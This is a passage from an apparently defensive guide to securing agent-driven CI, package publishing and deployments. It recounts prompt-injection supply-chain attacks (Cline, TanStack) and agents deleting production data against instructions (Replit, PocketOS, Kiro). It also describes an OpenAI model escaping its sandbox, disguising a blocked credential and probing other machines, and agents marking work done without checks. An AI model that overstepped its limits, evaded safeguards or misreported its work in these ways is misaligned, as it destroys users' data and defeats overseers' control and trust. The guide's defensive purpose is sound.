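The number of affected machines is also uncertain. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the bad version. LWN's headline, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), counts these as machines, but one machine can download a package several times, and CI jobs and security scanners download packages too. Another report in the AI Incident Database puts Cline's downloads at about 90,000 a week, or roughly 4,300 in an average eight hours. The 4,000 downloads therefore look like ordinary traffic, and the number of developers who ended up with OpenClaw could be much lower. Microsoft saw only a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

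OSV lists the severity as low, which is fair given the harm that occurred. But an attacker with the same access could have shipped an update that stole credentials from everyone who installed it.

### Which measures would have broken the chain

| Measure | Link it cuts in the Cline case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No cache in release jobs | Files from the triage job can't reach the release job | A few more minutes per build |
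| A clean runner for every release | None, because the triage job already ran on a fresh machine | Setup time on machines the organisation owns |
| A separate package and publisher for nightly builds | A nightly token can't publish the production version | Testers have to install a different package |
| Trusted publishing, with every stored token revoked | There is no long-lived token to steal and use later | Initial setup, and a check that old tokens really fail |
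| A signed record of each build | None, but its absence exposes a release made outside the usual workflow | Little for the publisher, more for users who check it |
| Human approval at the registry | An uploaded version stays unavailable until a maintainer approves it | Someone has to review every release |

### Caches, artefacts and runners

GitHub has since closed the cache route that Cline left open. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that workflows that outsiders can trigger can still read the default branch's cache but can no longer write to it. An affected job still runs but doesn't save its files to the cache, so a project that wants to keep the speed benefit needs another workflow to fill it.

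Pushes, schedules and manually started workflows can still write to the cache. An agent that reads the day's issues on a nightly schedule could poison it, because GitHub's rule depends on who can trigger the event, not on whose text the agent reads. Giving the release job's cache a different name doesn't help much, since any job with write access can choose the same name. A separate release repository would have its own cache, but for most projects it is simpler to follow Khan's advice and use no cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials, as Cline now does.

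The release job should also build the package from the merged commit instead of downloading one that the agent's job built. This builds the same code twice, which adds little time unless the build is very long. An organisation that supplies its own runners should reserve some for releases and wipe them after every job.

### Trusted publishing and leftover tokens

With trusted publishing, a registry accepts packages from a named workflow, identified through OpenID Connect, instead of from anyone who holds a stored token. After the incident, Cline made this its only way to publish to npm.

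Cline may already have been using trusted publishing. Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases were published that way, and Endor Labs shows a record of it for a nightly build. That may not be true of every release, because Cline told Khan on 11 February that its organisation's accounts had published the npm versions it audited. Either way, an old token still worked on 17 February. Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, told package maintainers to disable publishing through traditional tokens as well as turning on trusted publishing.

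npm plans to enforce part of this. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), tokens that skip two-factor authentication will lose the ability to publish directly around January 2027. They will still be able to upload a version for a person to approve.

Replacing stored tokens with short-lived ones doesn't protect a release job that runs hostile code. In May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) explains that the attacker misused a `pull_request_target` workflow, poisoned a cache and took the short-lived publishing token from the release runner's memory. InfoQ (2026) notes that the attacker didn't need to steal any npm credentials beforehand.

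A project can reduce this risk by building the package in one job and publishing it from another. Only the second job can request the publishing credential, and it doesn't install dependencies or run the project's code. Poisoned dependencies could still corrupt the package during the build, but they couldn't take the credential and publish other versions with it. This setup adds one more job to maintain.

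### What a build record proves

Build provenance is a signed record that links a published package to a source commit and the workflow run that built it. Version 2.3.0 of Cline had no such record. StepSecurity, the company where Likhith works, flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, partly because the record was missing. npm kept offering the release for almost eight more hours, so the missing record was a useful warning only to people who checked for one.

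Few users can check packages for a record by hand. Endor Labs considers this practical for the packages a project chooses directly, but those may bring in hundreds or thousands of others. Endor Labs wants package managers to be able to refuse a new version that lacks a record, especially if earlier versions had one.

A malicious package can also have a valid provenance record. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the TanStack packages had valid provenance because TanStack's real workflow had published them. The record correctly identified the workflow, but it couldn't show that the files restored from the cache were safe.

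Users have two simpler protections that don't depend on the publisher. Since July, version 12 of npm has blocked dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them. Blocking them should have stopped the one harmful change in Cline 2.3.0. A waiting period before adopting new versions would also have worked, because Cline withdrew the release within a day. StepSecurity sells a check that waits two days by default. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

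### Approving the package at the registry

npm's staged publishing puts the human check where a stolen token can't avoid it. Under the system in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), which became generally available in May, the release job uploads a finished package to a queue. A maintainer then has to approve it with two-factor authentication before anyone can install it. The upload itself needs no human, as InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026) points out, so the CI job can still run unattended.

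The gate protects a package only if every release has to pass through it. Maintainers can set trusted publishing to accept staged uploads only, but they also have to revoke any old token that can publish directly. The agent must not have access to the maintainer's npm login or second factor.

Approval also makes releases slower. *Staged publishing for supply-chain security*, by the maintainer of the JavaScript library nuqs, describes how planned bug fixes and features had to wait while the project split its automated release process in two. Nightly builds would need someone to approve a version every day. A separate nightly package, as Khan recommends, could skip approval without putting production users at risk.

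The maintainer also has to inspect the package before approving it, and npm lets them download the staged copy to do so. For the time-zone library, the maintainer would compare the package's contents with a build from the tagged commit and look for new install scripts or dependencies. An unexpected version with an added install script, like Cline 2.3.0, would be easy to spot, but a malicious change hidden in thousands of lines of generated code would be hard to spot.

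npm is also introducing batch approval, which covers up to 100 packages with a single two-factor challenge. This is a relief for a project with dozens of packages, but one careless click could have released a malicious version of all 42 TanStack packages. The time-zone library has only one package and publishes a few times a year, so its maintainer can afford to spend ten minutes checking each release.

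## Approving deployments and infrastructure changes

Publishing a new version of a package leaves the old versions in place, but a deployment can replace or delete something that people are already using. The best-known accidents of this kind involved no attacker. Suppose the time-zone library's website has a database of user accounts, and the maintainers want an agent to help run the site. They have to decide how much of the cloud account the agent can access, who approves its changes, and how they would restore the database if it were lost.

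### Five levels of deployment access

| Level | What the agent can do | Credential it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Edit code and deployment files in the repository | None | A merged mistake reaches production with the next deployment |
| Read-only diagnosis | Read logs, error rates and settings | A read-only cloud role | Private data leaks, or someone acts on a wrong diagnosis |
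| Proposing a plan | List what a change would create, alter or delete | A read-only cloud role | The approver misses a deletion in a long list |
| Deploying to a test environment | Change or delete anything in a copy of the site | A role in a separate test account | The copy shares a database or a token with production |
| Deploying to production behind a gate | Ask for a deployment, which another job carries out after approval | Permission to start the workflow, but no production credential | The approver lets a bad change through |

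An agent correcting a wrong date on the site needs no deployment or infrastructure access, since the fix goes live through the normal merge and deployment process. An agent investigating why the site is slow needs only read access. Teams often grant more than this because one broad role is easier to set up than several narrow ones.

Read-only access still carries some risk, because people act on what an agent tells them. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon traced one of a series of outages in its online shop to an engineer who followed an agent's inaccurate advice. The agent had inferred the advice from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said none of the outages involved AI-written code.

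For infrastructure, a plan is a useful middle level. Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files, can list the changes it would make before making them. The maintainers can then see that a proposed fix would delete the database and create a new one, which may be hard to tell from the text files. While working out the plan, Terraform can run external programs named in the configuration, so the job that makes the plan should hold only a read-only role.

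The top level is a staged write, in which a separate job signs in to the cloud account only after someone approves the agent's request.

### Protected environments

On GitHub and GitLab, an environment is a named destination for deployments, such as "production". A team can attach rules to an environment, and a job that deploys there waits until those rules are satisfied. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that a job can't access secrets stored in an environment until a required reviewer approves the job. GitLab's *Deployment approvals* describes a similar approval requirement with some different defaults.

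| Question | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| How many people must approve? | One, from a list of up to six people or teams | As many as the team's rules require |
| Can the person who started the deployment approve it? | Yes, unless the team forbids it | No, unless the team allows it |
| Can an administrator override the gate? | Yes, unless the team forbids it | An administrator can approve any deployment |
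| What happens after approval? | The job continues | Someone starts the job by hand |

GitHub's defaults allow one person to start a deployment and approve it. A team that uses agents should turn on the setting that prevents this. It should also turn off the administrator override, since an agent using an administrator's login might be able to force a deployment through. As in code review, the ban on self-approval may not stop someone from telling an agent to start a deployment from the agent's account and then approving it themselves. The agent's account should never be on the list of reviewers.

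A team can also restrict which branches may deploy. However, GitHub's "protected branches only" option lets every branch deploy if the repository has no branch protection rules. A wait timer can delay a job by between one minute and 30 days, which gives people time to cancel it.

According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, teams on the Free, Pro and Team plans can require reviewers for deployments only in public repositories. GitLab offers deployment approvals only on its paid tiers. A team without deployment approvals can have a person start production deployments by hand, using a credential that no automated job can read.

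As with npm's approval queue, an agent can bypass the reviewers if it finds a spare credential in the repository's general secrets or on a developer's laptop.

### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

In a staged rollout, a team sends a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and extends it to everyone. With automatic rollback, the deployment system returns to the previous version if a measure such as the error rate crosses a set limit. GitHub lets monitoring services such as Datadog approve or block deployments to an environment, although this feature is still in public preview. The job that deploys to everyone can then wait until the figures from the small group look normal.

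Both measures work well against mistakes that show up quickly in the metrics, such as crashes, but much less well against a bug that shows the wrong date. Suppose the website gets 10,000 visits an hour, 5% of visitors receive the new version, and the bug affects 2% of them. About ten people an hour would see the wrong date, and the error rate wouldn't change because nothing has crashed. Limiting the release to a small group reduces the harm, but someone still has to notice the bug.

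Changes that destroy data need a different kind of protection from code changes, because rolling back the code doesn't restore the data and a team can't try out a deletion on 5% of a database. If a new version drops a column from the accounts table, the column will still be missing after the team rolls back to the old version. It is safer to stop using the column first and delete it in a later deployment, after the new version has run without trouble for a while.

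### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, whose agent writes and runs software for users. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nothing should change. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

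Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. He called this unacceptable and offered a refund. Fortune (2025) reports that he announced three fixes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The freeze failed because it existed only as text in the agent's instructions. Separate databases with separate credentials would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored those instructions.

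The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he got the data back. Fortune describes a manual recovery, while Vanlightly, an engineer who wrote about the case, says Lemkin ran the rollback anyway. After an accident, people should check the recovery options themselves. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is not good evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible but false story.

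### Kiro at Amazon Web Services, December 2025

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report, based on four unnamed people, about an incident whose details are disputed. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had allowed the company's coding agent, Kiro, to change a live system. Kiro reportedly chose to delete the environment and recreate it, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although AWS would normally require it.

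Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or a person working manually could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customers had contacted it about it. It called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

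Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved, but in comments quoted by The Decoder it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It then introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. Both accounts therefore point to the same weakness, a role with too much access, however much the agent was to blame.

A second approver might well have stopped the change, provided they could see that it began with a deletion. Amazon says Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but the same engineer can accept that prompt or switch it off, so it does not replace review by a second person.

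### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a hosting provider. On 24 April, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by PocketOS's founder, Crane, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request that deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

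Crane had created the token to manage website domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. The project's rules and, by Crane's account, Cursor's own prompt both prohibited destructive actions unless the agent was asked to take them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers spent Saturday serving renters whose bookings they couldn't see.

Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the request and the token, says Railway has since recovered the database, and acknowledges that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has now given the API the same delay. Tom's Hardware also reports that PocketOS got its data back. Neither Crane nor Railway mentions a response from Cursor or Anthropic.

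Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the token-creation page didn't make the choice clear. The tokens he describes can be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but not to one kind of action. If the domains belonged to the production site, a token limited to production could presumably still have deleted the production volumes. Crane's demand for tokens limited by action is therefore reasonable, even if he was wrong that no limits existed.

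Railway also had an earlier warning. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a customer reports deleting the wrong production volume through the same API call on 13 April. Railway staff replied in another thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

### Deletion protection and separate backups

Deletion protection makes a resource hard to delete or easy to restore. Railway uses a 48-hour delay, and many cloud services offer a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off. The agent's credential must not be able to change that setting, or the agent can treat a blocked deletion as an error and turn the protection off.

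By August, Railway's two-day delay was hard even for staff to remove. When a customer wanted to delete an unneeded volume sooner, an automated reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) said that nobody could shorten the wait. This is irritating when the deletion is intentional, but it also prevents an agent or a hurried person from skipping the delay. Two days may not be enough, though. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume on a Friday afternoon, the time to undo it runs out on Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back at work.

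Warnings built into a particular tool protect less. Prisma's database tool refuses an agent's most destructive commands until a person consents. This works only if the tool detects that an agent is using it, and an agent can always reach the database another way, as the PocketOS agent did when it called Railway's API directly. Prisma itself argues that warnings aren't enough, while promoting a new version that it says is safer.

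Backups should be in a separate account where neither the agent nor the production system can delete them. Crane believed his recent backups had been in the deleted volume. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, but the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. For more than 30 hours, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. A team should therefore keep a copy it can restore without the provider's help, and practise restoring it. If the website's maintainers make a copy every night, they can lose at most about a day of new accounts.

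| Case | What would have prevented it | What would have limited the damage | What would not have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No production credential in development | A restore procedure that the user had already tried | A code freeze stated only in the instructions |
| Kiro | A narrower role or a second approver | Deletion protection on the live environment | A prompt that the same engineer could accept |
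| PocketOS | No production token within the agent's reach | Delayed deletion and a recent separate backup | A reviewer in the deployment pipeline, which the agent never used |

An approval gate would have helped in only some of these cases, so a team should deal with stray credentials first. Once the gate is the only way into production, it matters what the approver has agreed to.

### What an approval covers

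A reviewer usually approves one visible thing, such as a workflow file, but the run may read dozens of other files. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) calls the file presented for approval the entrypoint. The authority set is the entrypoint plus every other repository file the approved run is configured to read.

An approval record has to identify what the reviewer approved so that a later check can detect changes. It usually stores a digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Hossen says that such a record "binds" the files it covers. The binding is sound if it covers every file the run reads (the authority set), and exact if it covers those files and no others. An unsound binding can let an unapproved change through, while a sound but inexact one requires approval again when the only change is to a file the run doesn't read.

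| Binding | What the record stores | When it is sound | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-file | The digest of the entrypoint | Only if the run reads no other repository file | In the same case |
| Authority-set | One digest calculated from all the listed files | If the list is complete | If the list also contains nothing extra |
| Commit | The identifier of a snapshot of the whole repository, which the run must use | Always | Only if the run reads every file in the repository |

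The checker calculates the authority-set digest by sorting the file paths, computing a digest for each file, and then computing a single digest of the resulting list.

Suppose the website's `deploy.yml` runs `terraform apply`. Terraform loads `terraform/main.tf`, which loads `terraform/modules/iam/main.tf`, where the team sets the site's cloud permissions. These three files make up the authority set. A maintainer approves the deployment on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague edits the permissions file to let the website write to a storage bucket.

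Under a single-file binding, the checker compares only the digest of `deploy.yml`, which hasn't changed, so it deploys the new permission. Under an authority-set binding, the combined digest has changed, so the checker blocks the deployment until someone approves it again. Under a commit binding, the run uses Monday's snapshot, which doesn't contain the new permission.

If the colleague had only corrected a typo in the README, the authority-set approval would still be valid, but an approval bound to the commit would not cover the new snapshot. An added file is harder to catch because Terraform loads every configuration file in a module's folder, and a list of three named files would miss a fourth. The record has to bind the whole folder, including its file names.

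Hossen tried two such edits on local copies of public repositories. One gave a cloud role permission to write to a bucket, and the other changed a single line to lower the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A single-file check accepted both edits, but an authority-set check rejected them. Someone with ordinary permission to change the file could make either edit without forging an approval.

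For a single deployment, the simplest sound choice is to bind the approval to a commit. A GitHub run records the commit that started it, so the deployment job should check out exactly that commit. A job that checks out a branch by name after approval will run whatever the branch contains by then. Binding to a commit doesn't hold constant anything outside the repository, such as the state of the cloud account. With Terraform, a team can save the plan that the reviewer read and apply it, instead of letting Terraform generate a new one after approval.

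An approval tied to a specific commit can't serve as a standing approval, which is meant to last while the repository changes. Coding agents' approval rules usually match only the command's text, so a rule that allows `terraform apply` would keep allowing it no matter how much the Terraform files changed.

### How often the hidden files change

Hossen examined 5,251 commits from 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6%) did not change the entrypoint. These were ordinary changes, not attacks, but a check on the entrypoint alone would have missed all 296.

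The percentage is rough. Hossen's 95% interval runs from about 36% to 71%, and one repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits. Without it, the share falls to 43.6%. The share also varies by type of project. In projects where the other files determine what a release deploys, 145 of 184 relevant commits left the entrypoint unchanged, but in projects where a script generates the workflow files, only 1 of 24 left it unchanged.

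Hossen found the repositories by searching for known ways that one file leads to others, so the sample can't show how common such arrangements are on GitHub. Hossen excluded ten of the 30 candidates, leaving 20. Seven of the ten had file lists that Hossen couldn't complete, so the hardest cases may be missing. The count also includes every change to a file's contents, even a corrected comment, so it isn't the number of dangerous changes. Still, an approver who sees only the workflow file can't tell a corrected comment from a new permission.

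### The approval load over 200 commits

Suppose a team wants a standing approval for a deployment command and makes 200 commits over a few months. At the rates in Hossen's sample, about 21 of those commits would change the authority set (542 ÷ 5,251 × 200). About 9 would change the entrypoint, and about 11 would change only other files in the set (the counts don't add up to 21 because of rounding).

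| What the approval is tied to | Renewed approvals | Relevant changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the command | 0 | 21 |
| A single file | 9 | 11 |
| The authority set | 21 | 0, if the list is complete |
| The commit | 200 | 0 |

At five minutes each, 21 approvals take an hour and three-quarters, while 200 take more than 16 hours. Approval fatigue sets in quickly, so few people would read the two-hundredth request carefully. The authority-set binding requires 12 more approvals than the single-file one, for changes the single-file check would have missed.

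The averages cover a wide range of rates across project types. At those rates, 200 commits would require about 4 renewals for the policy files in the sample, but about 95 for workflows built from actions in the same repository. A team can get its own figure by counting how many of its last 200 commits touched the relevant files. If the count is close to 95, a standing approval is probably unsuitable, and approving each deployment would be simpler.

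The 200 in the last row applies only if every commit needs approval. A team that deploys once a week would need to approve only one commit a week.

### Whether an agent can list the files

Someone has to name the authority set, and the agent seems a natural choice because it has just read the repository. Hossen tested this in June 2026 with Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent wrote approval records for four tasks, eight times per task. Hossen excluded two runs in which Codex had read an earlier reference list. In 59 of the remaining 62 runs, the records covered every audited file in the workspace.

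Most of the successful records also bound files that the run didn't need, and only 24 matched the audited set exactly. The extra files are a fairly small problem because they lead to some unnecessary approvals. Two of the three failures were serious. In both, Claude Code bound five workflow files for a Terraform deployment but none of its 42 Terraform files, so a checker using either record would have accepted any change to the infrastructure. In the third, the agent wrote the file paths in the wrong format, so a checker would have rejected the record.

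The success rate of 59 in 62 comes from only four tasks, one of which involved a single file. Codex also ran with its reasoning turned off, so other settings might give different results. The variation between runs is more worrying than the average. Claude Code bound four different sets of files in eight runs of the same Terraform task, and its two bad records were as well formed as the good ones. Asking the agents whether one file was enough didn't work either. On the task that did depend on one file, they said it wasn't enough in 15 of 16 runs.

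Hossen recommends that the gate calculate the digest itself and treat the agent's list of files as a proposal. The list the gate uses can come from the deployment tool's own record of its inputs, from a list the team keeps and reviews in the repository, or from a rule that binds whole folders. For the website, the gate could bind `deploy.yml` and everything under `terraform`, but the maintainers should also check for files outside that folder. In two of Hossen's three multi-file tasks, a folder rule would have missed one of the audited files because it was elsewhere in the repository.

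## Recording agent actions, testing the boundaries and stopping a run

An approval record shows what someone agreed to, but not what the agent then did. Suppose the time-zone library's fixing agent opens a pull request that changes a release script as well as the date function. To find out why, the maintainers need a record, made during the run by something outside the agent, of whose text it read, which commands it ran and what else it tried to change.

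### What to record and where to find it

In Agentic Workflows, GitHub logs network destinations at the firewall, model requests at the proxy and tool calls at the gateway. These logs are better evidence than anything the agent writes, because the agent can't easily alter them. The table is based mainly on GitHub's *Artifacts*, which lists the files each run saves.

| What to record | Where to find it | What it leaves out |
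|---|---|---|
| Who started the run | The workflow run and the audit log | The author of the issue, if someone else added the label |
| The prompt | `prompt.txt` | Anything the agent fetched later |
| Model and harness settings | `aw_info.json` | Later changes to the model behind the same name |
| Tool calls | The gateway's logs | Actions that don't go through the gateway |
| Network contacts | The firewall's `access.log`, saved with a copy of its policy | The data sent to each host |
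| Requested changes | `agent_output.json` | Whether each change happened |
| Completed changes | `safe-output-items.jsonl` | Changes made by any other route |
| Approvals | The pull request and the deployment history | The files that the approver didn't see |

A smaller usage summary is quicker to download, but it gives only the name, size, timing and outcome of each tool call. The maintainers need the full logs to find an injected instruction.

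They can also compare the unusual run with an earlier, normal one. The audit command described in GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* lists new domains, domains that changed from blocked to allowed, and differences in tool and shell use. A release script that appeared after the agent contacted an unfamiliar site would deserve a close look.

According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, enterprise owners can see 180 days of Copilot agent activity, including who initiated each event and the session ID if there was one. A separate feature provides full prompts, responses and tool calls. GitHub (2026) released it in July as a public preview for enterprises that manage their users' accounts. These enterprises can stream the data to their own log store or download the last 48 hours of it. GitHub shortens streamed records over 1 MB and marks them as truncated, so the log may be missing part of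 a very long file that the agent read.

### Whose name is on a commit

GitHub lists Copilot's cloud agent as the author of its commits and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Each commit message also links to the session log (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). Since April, the agent has also signed its commits (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). The signature shows that the commit came from the agent and hasn't been altered since, but an investigator still needs the log to tell whether the agent was following the maintainer's task or a stranger's injected instruction.

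GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says that users can archive cloud sessions but not delete them, which helps an investigation. Users can delete sessions that ran on their own machines. Anyone with access to the repository can view cloud sessions by default, so people should keep private details out of their prompts.

An agent on a developer's laptop normally commits under the developer's Git identity. Giving the agent a separate identity makes its ordinary commits easy to recognise, but a hijacked agent could still put the developer's name on an unsigned commit, or sign a commit as the developer if it can reach their signing key.

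A project that only links to its session logs may lose them when it changes hosting services. TODO Group (2026) describes a demonstration of signed statements about AI-assisted work that move with the repository, so people can verify them offline or on another platform. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a similar signed record that links an agent's session to its outcome, and notes that no widely adopted standard exists yet.

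### Why the agent's own summary isn't enough

The model that did the work also writes the summary, and it may report a check it never ran. Khan and K S (2026), two Intel researchers, measured in *Soei* how often completed work lacked a check. They analysed 45 Copilot sessions from one developer's computer, recorded between April and October 2026.

The agent edited code in 893 exchanges with the developer. An estimated 23.4% of these ended without any check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Checks were defined broadly enough to include running the changed program or opening the page in a browser. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks.

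The agent also marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, and for 186 of them (57.8%) no check had run between the edit and the tick. That figure probably overstates how much work went unchecked, because an agent that ticks off five items and then runs the whole test suite once would count as having five unchecked items.

Another 40 of the 3,548 edits the agent requested (1.1%) never succeeded. A log that records only requests would show these changes as if they had happened, so the table lists requested and completed changes separately.

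The data come from the first author's own sessions, and he also judged whether the software had classified the checks correctly. The percentages may be quite different for other developers and agents. But the study is decent evidence that "done" often means only that the agent has stopped working. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats "reviewed", "tested" and "done" as claims that need evidence.

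Full logs can leak secrets. Khan and K S found text resembling credentials in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions, mostly because the agent repeated it in messages and commands. Their prototype keeps a separate record that omits prompts, commands and file contents. This record contained no credential matches and took up a fifth of the space, but without the original text, investigators can't tell which sentence hijacked an agent. A team could keep the small record for years and the full logs for a few months, with access limited to the people who investigate incidents.

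The small record also makes tampering visible. Each entry contains a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry invalidates all the later ones. Someone who can rewrite the whole file could recalculate every hash, so the team should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else.

A 48-hour download is also a poor archive. When one of the sessions used a file that another had written, the median gap between the two was 8.8 days. By the time a planted file causes trouble, the download may no longer cover the session that created it.

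### Evidence that expires when the code changes

Even a genuine test result can be out of date. If the agent tests the library's calendar module and then edits the date module that the calendar uses, the earlier result no longer shows that the calendar works.

Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, tie each claim to a fingerprint of the code that it covers. The software first maps which modules import which others. It then calculates each module's fingerprint F from the module's contents and the fingerprints of everything it imports:

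F(m) = H(contents of m, F(d₁), …, F(dₖ))

H is a hash function and d₁ to dₖ are the modules that m imports. Modules that import each other share one fingerprint. Editing the date module therefore changes the calendar's fingerprint and invalidates its test result, but results for unrelated modules remain valid. Hossen's authority-set binding does much the same for approvals.

The researchers simulated random edits to four modules in each of five public repositories. Their method required fresh evidence for between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims, depending on the repository. Tying claims to the whole repository would have required fresh evidence for every claim. Fingerprinting only the module named in the claim missed 23% to 68% of the results that were out of date.

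Assay also has a merge gate that uses no model. It blocked nine scripted attempts to cheat and let three legitimate changes through. In one attempt, a script broke the code and replaced the failing test with a placeholder, and a careless reviewer accepted the result. The gate still blocked the merge because fewer tests had run than before. The gate would not catch an agent that rewrote the time-zone test to expect the wrong day, because the number of tests would stay the same.

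The same people wrote the cheats and the checks, and no AI agent took part in the evaluation. For most languages, the software finds imports with simple text patterns, so it can miss a dependency and treat an outdated result as current. The gate also relies on the agent being unable to read the signing key. It's a promising way to organise evidence, but reviewers still have to judge whether the tests are any good.

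### Testing the boundaries

The easiest way to test the boundaries is to replace the agent with a short script that doesn't use a model. Maintainers can run it in a temporary copy of the repository with dummy secrets, where it tries to read the model key, contact an unlisted website, push to the main branch and save a file in the release job's cache. A firewall or a token's permissions should allow or block the same action every time, so a few attempts are usually enough. Maintainers should repeat the test whenever they update the harness or edit the workflow.

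Testing whether an agent follows injected text requires running the model, and doing this in a simulator is easier than setting up real repositories. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live GitHub runs over 69 attack channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task such as reviewing a pull request. In the live runs, attacks succeeded in 14 of the channels.

| Simulator | Real successes it predicted | Real successes it missed | False alarms |
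|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 (71.4%) | 8 |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 (100%) | 0 |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 (100%) | 0 |

The misses occurred because the simulated machine lacked things the attacks depended on. In one attack, the attacker asks the agent to print the repository token that the checkout step leaves in Git's configuration. No checkout has taken place in the simulators, so the command prints nothing, and each simulator recorded a failed attack even when the model had done what the attacker wanted.

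AgentDojo's false alarms had the opposite cause. It predicted that attacks would succeed when the real sandbox blocks them, for example by removing a secret from the environment before a command runs.

Overall accuracy does not show whether a tool can predict successful attacks. InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live result on 79.7% of channels, the same score a tool would get by always predicting that the attack would fail. AgentDojo agreed on 73.9%, although it was the only one of the three to predict any successful attack.

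The miss rates don't apply to CI attacks in general, because the researchers deliberately built six of their ten attack tasks around things that exist only on a live runner, a setting these simulators weren't designed for. Simulation is still an easy way to compare how readily models follow injected text, but a team can't use it to determine whether its own workflow is safe.

Live tests also have to use the same access an attacker would have. An attack from the owner's account can succeed where the same attack from an outside fork would never start, so the maintainers need a test account with no access to the project. When the result depends on the model, they need many runs. By GitInject's statistical method, ruling out a success rate above 5% would take 73 failed attacks in a row. A boundary that works whatever the model does takes much less testing.

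### Watching the whole sequence of actions

Permission rules and classifiers mostly check one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this approach failed with an internal model built to work for very long periods. Staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model and told it to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then opened a public pull request.

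The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, and the sandbox that should have stopped it had a hole, so no attacker was involved. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In August, OpenAI also reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July during a security evaluation, with no outside attacker directing them.

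In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential and tried again. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but together they were an attempt to get around a limit. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the actions seem to be heading past a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had tended to lose track of them in long sessions.

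To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The company says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that the misses were all of low severity, but it gives no numbers. Some misses seem to have been harmless partly by luck. The model tried to log in to other employees' machines and failed. It also issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. Either action could have been serious on a production server.

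A small team can't build a monitor like this, but it can watch for repeated blocked requests. According to GitHub's *Debugging Workflows*, the firewall log lists every allowed or blocked connection. One blocked request is usually an ordinary mistake, such as a missing package site. Twenty blocked requests to different hosts suggest that the agent is trying to get around the firewall. GitHub's audit reports use files saved during the run, so they are more useful for finding a bad run afterwards than for stopping one. A time limit on every agent job is a crude safeguard, but it could help, since the model that got out of OpenAI's sandbox needed an hour to do it.

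### Stopping a run and recovering

The targets below are suggestions for a project the size of the time-zone library. A company with a production system would want shorter targets for the first two steps.

| Step | What to do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt runs | Cancel running and queued agent jobs, then disable the workflows that start them | No agent job running or waiting after 5 minutes |
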